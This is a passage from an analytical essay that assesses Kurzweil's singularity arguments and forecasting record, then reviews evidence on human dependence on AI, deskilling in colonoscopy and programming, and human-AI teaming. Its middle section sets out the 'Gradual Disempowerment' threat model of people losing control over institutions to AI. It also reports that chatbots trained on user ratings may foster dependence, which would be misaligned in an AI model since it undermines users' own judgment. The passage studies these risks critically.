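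The first of these mechanisms is real, since engineers design chips on computers. But it guarantees acceleration only if the problems do not get harder as fast as the tools get better. Hanson made this point about chip design, and it is the basis of the "complexity brake" that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later proposed. The second depends on budgets, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever. The third has happened four times in computing, but nothing ensures that a replacement will be ready when the next method reaches its limit. Airliners, for example, moved from propellers to jets and then stayed at roughly the same cruising speed for sixty years.

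In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) answers the airliner objection by limiting the law to information technologies, on the grounds that storing or moving a bit takes almost no resources. His example of a technology outside the law is the razor, which went from one blade to two to four but never to eight. This limit makes the law more believable, but the law can now support a forecast for technology as a whole only if everything important becomes information technology. Kurzweil does expect this to happen to medicine.

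### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

His most quoted number comes from a short sum. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Taking the rate in 2000 as one year of progress per year, and counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the twenty-first century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1024) = 20,460 years of progress.

The same rule gives Kurzweil's other claim, that a century of progress will take only 25 years (20 + 40 + 40). A smooth doubling gives a somewhat smaller total:

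∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,760

The difference between the two methods matters little, because Kurzweil says only "on the order of" 20,000 years. Both put about a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024.

The sum is correct, but nobody has defined a year of progress well enough to measure one. Readers in 2026 can still roughly judge its implication that the first 26 years of this century should have produced about five times as much progress as the whole of the twentieth. The twentieth century began before the airplane and produced antibiotics, nuclear power, the computer and the moon landing. The claim might be arguable in computing and AI, but it is plainly false in transport, energy, housing and most of medicine.

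Kurzweil complains that other forecasters take an "intuitive linear view", assuming that the next fifty years will bring roughly as much change as the last fifty. The Human Genome Project is a good example in his favor. In 1990 researchers had just spent a year sequencing a ten-thousandth of the genome, so finishing in fifteen years looked absurd, but the amount sequenced kept doubling and they finished on time.

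Kurzweil's prediction about weight-loss drugs was less accurate. At a 2003 conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would take five to ten years, because experimenters had already produced the effect in mice. More than twenty years later, the most successful weight-loss drugs work mainly by making people want to eat less. Turning a result in mice into a safe drug meant solving a series of separate problems, unlike DNA sequencing, where the amount sequenced could keep doubling.

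### Six epochs and the dates

*The Singularity Is Near* sets the law in a history of the universe with six epochs. In each epoch, patterns of information take a new form, which then helps to create the next one:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: DNA stores the results of evolution.
3. Brains: animals store information in patterns of neurons.
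4. Technology: people store it in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, where the Singularity begins.
6. The universe "wakes up": intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns matter and energy into computers.

The first four are a reasonable, if selective, summary of the past. The last two are forecasts that don't follow from the first four. Kurzweil even suggests that civilization might find a way around the speed of light, though he calls this highly speculative.

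The dates come from computing. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gives the hardware needed to reproduce the functions of the brain as between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he uses the higher figure to be cautious. The lower one is Moravec's. The book then sets out these steps:

- By 2010, supercomputers have enough power to emulate human intelligence.
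- By about 2020, machines the size of a personal computer do too.
- By the mid-2020s, researchers have effective software models of human intelligence.
- By the end of 2029, a computer passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Kurzweil has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.
- In 2045, the Singularity arrives.

Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045, sixteen years after his 2029 date for human-level AI, because he thought it required much more machine intelligence than the first such AI would provide. He calculated that the machine intelligence built in 2045 alone would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates and predicts that people will link their brains to computers in the 2030s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes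 him as still expecting an AI by 2029 that can "do everything that any human being can do".

Kurzweil deserves credit for keeping the same dates for two decades, since many AI forecasters pushed theirs back. But his argument for 2029 always had a gap between hardware and software. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that he argued software would develop fast without measuring this in years or comparing it with hardware. He expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it region by region in increasing detail, and then to copy them. Instead, developers trained large neural networks on text and images with little help from brain scans. Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as he predicted, he will have been mostly wrong about how it would be developed.

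### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

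The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events because several are stages in human ancestry, such as the first primates and the first upright walkers. Someone could pick similar stages in the ancestry of cows, which were also evolving all that time, and get a countdown that ends with cows. The technological events are open to the same complaint. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil's Exponential Mythology* (2009) criticizes the chart for including personal computers but leaving out aircraft, nuclear weapons and the moon landings.

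Kurzweil had tried to deal with this in the book. He plotted key events from fifteen lists compiled by other people, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped events from thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which also fell near the line.

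This shows that Kurzweil did not produce the line by picking his own favorites, but all the lists share a bias. People know far more about the last thousand years than about any thousand years in the Stone Age, and they find recent changes more important. Any modern list of the events that shaped the world will therefore crowd toward the present. Adding more lists reduces the random error but not this bias. The fifteen lists are also not fully independent, since two of them are by Modis. A better test would define a milestone in advance, using a rule that works equally well for every period.

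The scales are also a problem. The line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. The political blogger Kevin Drum extended it and reported in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued more generally in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a chart measuring time backward from today on a logarithmic scale will put the singularity at today, whenever someone draws it. For example, a chart drawn by Benjamin Franklin would have put the singularity in his own lifetime.

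Kelly is right about the chart because, on a line like Kurzweil's, each gap between events is a roughly constant fraction of the time left until the present. If the fraction is one half, an event four billion years ago is followed by another two billion years ago, then one billion, and so on, with infinitely many events before today. This is hyperbolic growth, like that of the population formula, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. The linear version of his chart has the same shape as the curve of 1/x that he prints five pages later to explain a mathematical singularity.

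Kurzweil told both critics that a chart of this type shows only that change has sped up in the past, and that nobody may extend its line into the future. For forecasts, he wrote, a chart must show time on an ordinary scale, as in his charts of computing power and of how quickly people adopt new inventions. This is a fair reply, but without the milestones, billions of years of evolution no longer support his forecast, which rests on about a century of data, mostly about computers. The milestones also cannot be the source of his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, because on their line the doubling time shrinks from billions of years to a few years.

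### S-curves and the missing knee

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, thinks the Singularity will not happen. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that every natural process that seems to grow exponentially turns out to follow an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens out toward a ceiling. The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

x = M / (1 + e^(−kt))

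Here M is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. The curve falls below its initial exponential by a fraction equal to the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 1 percent, which nobody would notice in real data. By the time the gap reaches 10 percent, the curve is at 10 percent of the ceiling and can grow only another tenfold.

Kurzweil says that technology is reaching the "knee" of its curve. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both object that an exponential has no knee. Modis suggests that the nearest thing to one is the point where an S-curve starts to fall below the exponential it had followed. If so, a visible knee is a sign that growth will soon slow, with about a tenfold increase left.

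Kurzweil now agrees that the curve itself has no special point. In his reply to Kelly, he sensibly defends the knee as a threshold in how growth affects people. He says that when the early Internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, although the two increases look identical on a logarithmic chart.

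Kurzweil also accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, and says that the next technology starts a new one. Modis (2011) replies in *There Will Be No Singularity* that growth slows between successive S-curves. Kurzweil's chart of computing shows no obvious slowdowns through four changes of method, so his account fits the twentieth century better.

Modis has proposed a test for the period since then, using the canonical milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that an exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic trend puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But Modis is judging his own forecast, and it is hard to decide what counts as a milestone. Someone else might include the smartphone, or the neural networks that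 took over image recognition in 2012.

### What $1,000 buys

Computing power per dollar is the part of the argument that people can measure. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in November 2011, only about a year after Kurzweil's date for supercomputers.

Inexpensive computers fell well short of Kurzweil's forecast. In 1999 he predicted that a computer costing about $4,000 would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2019. A blog post, *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. That slightly overstates the gap, because graphics cards did far more arithmetic for the money. Adjusted for inflation, Kurzweil's budget was about $6,000, enough for five of Nvidia's $1,199 cards from 2018. Together they performed about 70 trillion calculations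 per second, so the forecast was still nearly 300 times too high.

Moravec did much better. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 105 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. That price is almost exactly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, so his 100 trillion operations a second arrived in the decade he predicted, ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer. In his book, Kurzweil predicted a hundred times as much by about 2020, and the same card falls short of that by a factor of about 120.

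The difference comes partly from the target and partly from the speed of improvement. In November 2006 Nvidia's best consumer card cost $599 and performed about 350 billion operations a second. Between that card and the 2025 one, performance per dollar rose about 140-fold after inflation, doubling every two and a half years. If it had doubled every year, it would have risen about 260,000-fold. Two cards are a small sample, but the choice of cards can't explain a gap this large.

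Kurzweil's defenders can reasonably reply that AI programs work well with very short, imprecise numbers, and that chip designers have concentrated on those. Nvidia rates the 2025 card at about 3,350 trillion operations a second on such numbers. Using that figure shortens the doubling time to about eighteen months and reduces the shortfall to a factor of four. Nobody knows how precise a "calculation" in the brain is, so neither count is clearly right, but growth is slower than Kurzweil's curve by either one.

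The successor to Moore's law that Kurzweil predicted has not arrived either. He thought carbon nanotube circuits were the best candidate, but chipmakers still make silicon chips by photolithography, which he had expected to reach its limits by 2019. In one later update of his computing chart, the seven newest points are all Nvidia graphics processors.

### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil also offers his past predictions as evidence for the law. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so other people have been able to check two of the lists. The results differ enormously:

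| Predictions for | Scored by | Number | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong | Partly right or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 65% | 10% |

Kurzweil scored 115 of his 147 predictions as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that the predicted development was only a few years away, which he thought fair because he had made predictions for decades rather than single years. Counting the first two categories as correct gives 86 percent, and people have continued to cite this figure for years. *Futurist predictions*, a review of several forecasters' records, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis describing the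 147 as the predictions Kurzweil has made since the 1990s, but they all come from one book and concern one year.

The independent scores for 2009 come from *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts. He split the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A colleague ran the second group separately. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong repeated the exercise with new volunteers, who were instructed to judge only accuracy and ignore how trivial a prediction was. Half of their ratings were plain "false".

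Much of the disagreement over the 2009 predictions is about wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He scored this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. Most readers in 1999 would have understood him to mean computers built into the clothes. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his 2005 statement that "by 2010 computers will disappear", which he could defend by pointing to small computers inside other products. The volunteers may have scored him too harshly, since some probably had not heard of products that existed but sold badly.

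The independent scores are more believable, if only because the scorers had no stake in the answer. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. But nobody has a good baseline for "chance" here, and nobody scored a rival's list from 1999 in the same way. Many of the predictions are also correlated. Thirty-four volunteers reviewed the 2019 list, for example, and five of its statements were judged false by everyone who rated them. Most of those five concerned convincing virtual reality.

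Kurzweil's accuracy seems to depend on the subject of a prediction as well as how far ahead the prediction is. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The speech recognition, machine translation and wide use of neural networks he predicted had all arrived by 2019 or soon after, but he also predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred for 2019, when the American figure was about 79. If that pattern holds, his date for human-level AI deserves more trust than his date for linking brains to computers, because linking them requires both new hardware and new biology.

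## Dependence on machines, from Samuel Butler to AI assistants

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book whose predictions those volunteers scored, also quotes a warning that machines will gain control of people simply because people come to depend on them. Versions of that warning are much older than the computer. Dependence is the first of the six stages and the only one that clearly began long ago.

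### From Butler to Kaczynski

The English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, under the name Cellarius. He suggested that machines were also evolving, and that they were gaining on people and would eventually enslave them, as Osborne relates in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. Butler's machines did not have to be intelligent. He thought the slavery had already started because more and more people spent their lives tending machines. He wanted people to destroy every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. That conclusion does not follow, because people can be unable to give something up without being enslaved by it, as was true of farming in 1863.

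Butler reworked the essay for *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The novel includes an estimate that people who lost all their machines, and all knowledge of how to make more, would die out within six weeks.

Butler feared that machines would flourish at people's expense. In "The Machine Stops" (1909), E. M. Forster feared instead that they would break. His characters live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air and conversation. Even its technicians each understand only one part of it. When the Machine begins to fail, so does the equipment that repairs it, and the people in the cells die.

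The warning in Kurzweil's book comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it the most troubling passage in the book and reprinted it in Wired's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) pointed out that sensationalists seized on the quotation, although Joy's main subject was technology that copies itself.

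In the text that Wired printed, Kaczynski first supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then people can't switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". He also considers a future in which people keep control, but expects a small elite to hold most of it.

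Kaczynski's version therefore puts dependence after machines surpass people. Only Butler's and Forster's versions support the usual order, in which dependence comes first.

Joy wanted researchers to give up some technologies before anyone came to rely on them. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that their development was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

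Taken together, these accounts contain four steps:

1. Convenience: people use a machine because it saves them effort.
2. Loss of skill: they get worse at doing the work without it, or never learn how.
3. Delegated judgment: they let the machine decide what to do.
4. Inability to withdraw: they could not stop using it without unbearable losses.

Each step makes the next easier but not certain. For example, most drivers could not build a car, but they still decide where to go.

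### How much people use AI

The polling company Gallup asks a random sample of American employees how often they use AI at work. The first two rows of the table come from its *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. The third comes from a survey of 23,717 employees that Kemp describes in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and the last comes from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

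| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

AI use is growing quickly, but in August 2026 about two thirds of employees still used it less than a few times a week, if at all. Among employees whose organizations had adopted AI, 65 percent told Gallup in May that it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, though most report no change in mental effort.

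Outside work the numbers are larger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). CTV News reported that it had 900 million in late February, although the two counts may not cover the same products.

These figures measure little beyond convenience. Employees can misjudge their own habits, and a weekly user might ask one trivial question or rely on the program for everything. To measure dependence, researchers would have to ask people how they managed when the AI was unavailable.

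### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centers that had introduced such a program, and compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

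Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the program was introduced. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall was larger at centers that started with higher detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. But a center with an unusually high detection rate in one period tends to have a lower rate in the next, with or without AI.

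A Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
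|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from the first phase to the last in either group.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, a habit that could carry over into the next examination and then fade.

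But the Norwegian trial is too small to settle the question. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of two, so a loss nearly as big as the Polish one is still possible. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced ones reached the last phase about seventeen months after the first, and what they learned from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss.

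Learners face a different danger, because they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener to learn.

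Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it covers only one short session, and it can't show whether the gap would last, whether the AI group would catch up once they needed the knowledge, or whether AI takes away a skill someone already has.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles, in which people worked alone, then with help on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse in the last phase. Here too, the people who asked may have been those who found the puzzles harder.

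A longer study suggests that the effect depends on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The study treats a pattern in their practice records as a possible sign that AI is replacing practice. This pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had been on the rosters of two elite competitions. One explanation is that the competitions, which forbid AI, admit only people who use it to practice more rather than to avoid practice, but the records can't prove this.

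*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't record what anyone learned. As a result, nobody can yet say whether AI is making whole professions less skilled. The assistant's design may also matter. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that users hand over less to the assistant when its feedback makes them think about their own thinking.

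### Letting the machine decide

A doctor who relies on a program to spot growths still decides what to do about them. People depend on machines more when they also delegate their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind of delegation, comes mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations without people reading them, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values.

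One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before replying. They apparently sent the messages with little or no change and immediately returned for the next one. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

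Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Severe cases of handing over a personal decision were rarer still. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a small fraction amounts to many conversations, but these rates are far too low to suggest that people in general have stopped making their own decisions.

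Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings might therefore encourage dependence without meaning to.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because they could see single conversations but seldom what users did next. They also did not compare their findings with life before chatbots, when people already asked friends, priests and astrologers what to do, and some surely sent love letters written by a friend.

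Medicine offers a cleaner test because some answers are right and others wrong. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Doctors with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors appear to have deferred to it too little. In other studies, doctors deferred too much, and even those trained in how AI works followed its advice when it was wrong.

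The trial gives some support to Kaczynski's mechanism. If a machine does better alone than with a doctor, a hospital has a reason to take the doctor out of the decision, even if nobody is lazy or careless. But the trial's written cases leave out examining the patient and much else that doctors do.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski explained why individual decisions would pass to machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would then happen to governments, markets and culture. Their argument runs as follows:

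1. These institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI does the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already profits from harming people, AI can help it do so more effectively.
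5. Trouble spreads, since a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying.
6. In the end people can no longer affect what happens to them, and might not even be able to secure food and shelter.

No machine has to plot against anyone, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asks.

The argument depends mostly on the second point. For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Governments educate citizens partly so they can tax productive workers, and they avoid provoking the population from which they recruit police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes from AI to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less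 responsive to their citizens.

The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. These cases suggest that people can keep deliberate influence when the economy no longer needs their work. They don't settle the matter, because no country has yet tried to keep a democracy going while needing almost nobody's labor. Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and most pensioners have working relatives who care what happens to them.

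People might be unable to stop relying on machines for two reasons. The first, which Forster described, is that nobody remembers how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so the skills could disappear before the machines are ready. The second reason is competition. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in command may fall behind its rivals.

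An agreement among all the competitors could in principle solve this second problem, as it could the race that Vinge thought nobody could stop. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies gaining from AI would use their wealth to turn governments and public opinion against any such agreement. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out resistance. In the story, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides toward disaster with no serious opposition. Historically, people have organized against technologies that threatened them, and governments have changed course. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, whether or not such AI is ever built.

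This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Strikes, for example, work because employers need the strikers. If AI removes that need, people would have to resist early, while they still had leverage.

The case for this last step therefore rests more on reasoning and historical comparison than on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

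### Dependence without loss of control

People already depend on electricity about as completely as Kaczynski feared they would depend on machines. If a rich country permanently shut down its power grid, it would lose its water supply, hospitals and most of its food within weeks, and many people would die. Yet nobody thinks the grid is in control. Kaczynski treats two conditions as one: that people can't switch a system off, and that they can't understand or correct its decisions. Electricity meets only the first, because engineers can repair the grid and people decide what to use the power for.

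The calculator is a closer comparison, because it replaced a mental skill. Many people now do arithmetic worse than their grandparents did, and few of them mind. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a calculator's user still decides which sum to do and what the result means, while AI can increasingly make those decisions too. This is a fair point about delegating judgment, but it doesn't show that every lost skill is a danger. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. Someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to live as they wish.

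The benefits of using AI can also outweigh the loss of a skill. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women that Sánchez describes, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading the scans by 44 percent. In one trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of about 14 points. If that gain is real and doctors also become 6 points worse without AI, as in Poland, average detection would still improve as long as AI assisted more than about 30 percent of examinations.

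That sum mixes results from different countries, and it fails if AI brings no gain. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so any loss of skill would have come with no benefit. Beginners gained the most, but they also have the most left to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, though the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. Average detection rates can also hide a further problem, which is that noticing the AI's mistakes takes the same skill that may be fading.

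Dependence can also grow without any of the later stages, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett expected. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he treated machines that overtake people as possible in principle but a distraction from a nearer danger. He thought people already relied on the Internet so heavily that a crash could cause panic and destroy society within days. He worried about "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The best AI systems of 2026 are far from clueless, so it is safer to trust them with some decisions, but people are also more tempted to let them make all the others.

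Conversely, Good's intelligence explosion could begin in a laboratory while most of the public had never used AI. The only dependence that matters directly to his argument is AI developers' reliance on AI for their own research.

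## Augmenting human minds, from interactive computing to brain implants

Vinge hoped people might become superhuman by working closely with computers, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. Both ideas go back to the early 1960s, when a programmer typically handed over a stack of punched cards and waited hours for the printout.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people and computers to think together in real time. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes a record he kept of his own work in 1957. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, converting figures, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once spent hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses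 and judge results, while computers did the clerical work in between.

His record implies a limit on the gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.85 and an infinitely fast computer, this comes to 6.7. That is a large gain, but the 85 percent comes from Licklider's records of himself alone, a sample he admitted was inadequate.

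Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, leaving about fifteen years to use the partnership. He wrote that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500".

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued that people in modern societies were already heavily augmented by language, methods of working and training, as well as by physical tools. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, so that a writer could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. This would make more complicated ways of working practical, which would in turn change how the writer did other tasks. He gave no figure for the total gain. Much of what he wanted is now ordinary office software, which has made people more productive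 but not superhuman.

### Human-computer teams

The best-known test of this partnership was in chess. In 1993, Vinge included human-computer chess teams in his list of amplification projects, and Kasparov played the first prominent match of this kind in 1998. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, largely because they were better at comparing the programs' suggestions and deciding which positions to examine longer.

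The advantage lasted perhaps ten or fifteen years. Programs improved until people could rarely spot a mistake in their play. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, almost every game now ends in a draw. A person who overrules the program is far more likely to choose a worse move than a better one.

A weaker partner can make a team less accurate than its stronger member would be alone. Suppose a machine answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly. A person checks the answers, corrects half of the ten errors, and wrongly overrules a tenth of the 90 correct answers. The team gains five correct answers and loses nine, so it scores 86. If the machine improves to 99, a person who corrects and overrules answers at the same rates brings the score down to about 90.

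Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to beat their stronger member when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, though few of the experiments tested creation. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most used much weaker AI than people use now.

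Two experiments published in 2025 found large gains from working with AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 Procter & Gamble professionals work on new product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had more than 2,000 people make advertisements. Those paired with an AI agent produced about 60 percent more per worker than those paired with another person, and their ads had better text but worse images. Both experiments compared people with AI to people without it, so neither shows what people added beyond what the AI could do alone.

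For the network algorithm of November 2026, people mainly checked and simplified the AI's ideas. People still contribute when they have information the machine lacks, such as how a patient looks or what a customer really wants, and they also choose the problem. But these contributions depend on information and goals, and they do not make the person more intelligent.

### Brain implants and their data rates

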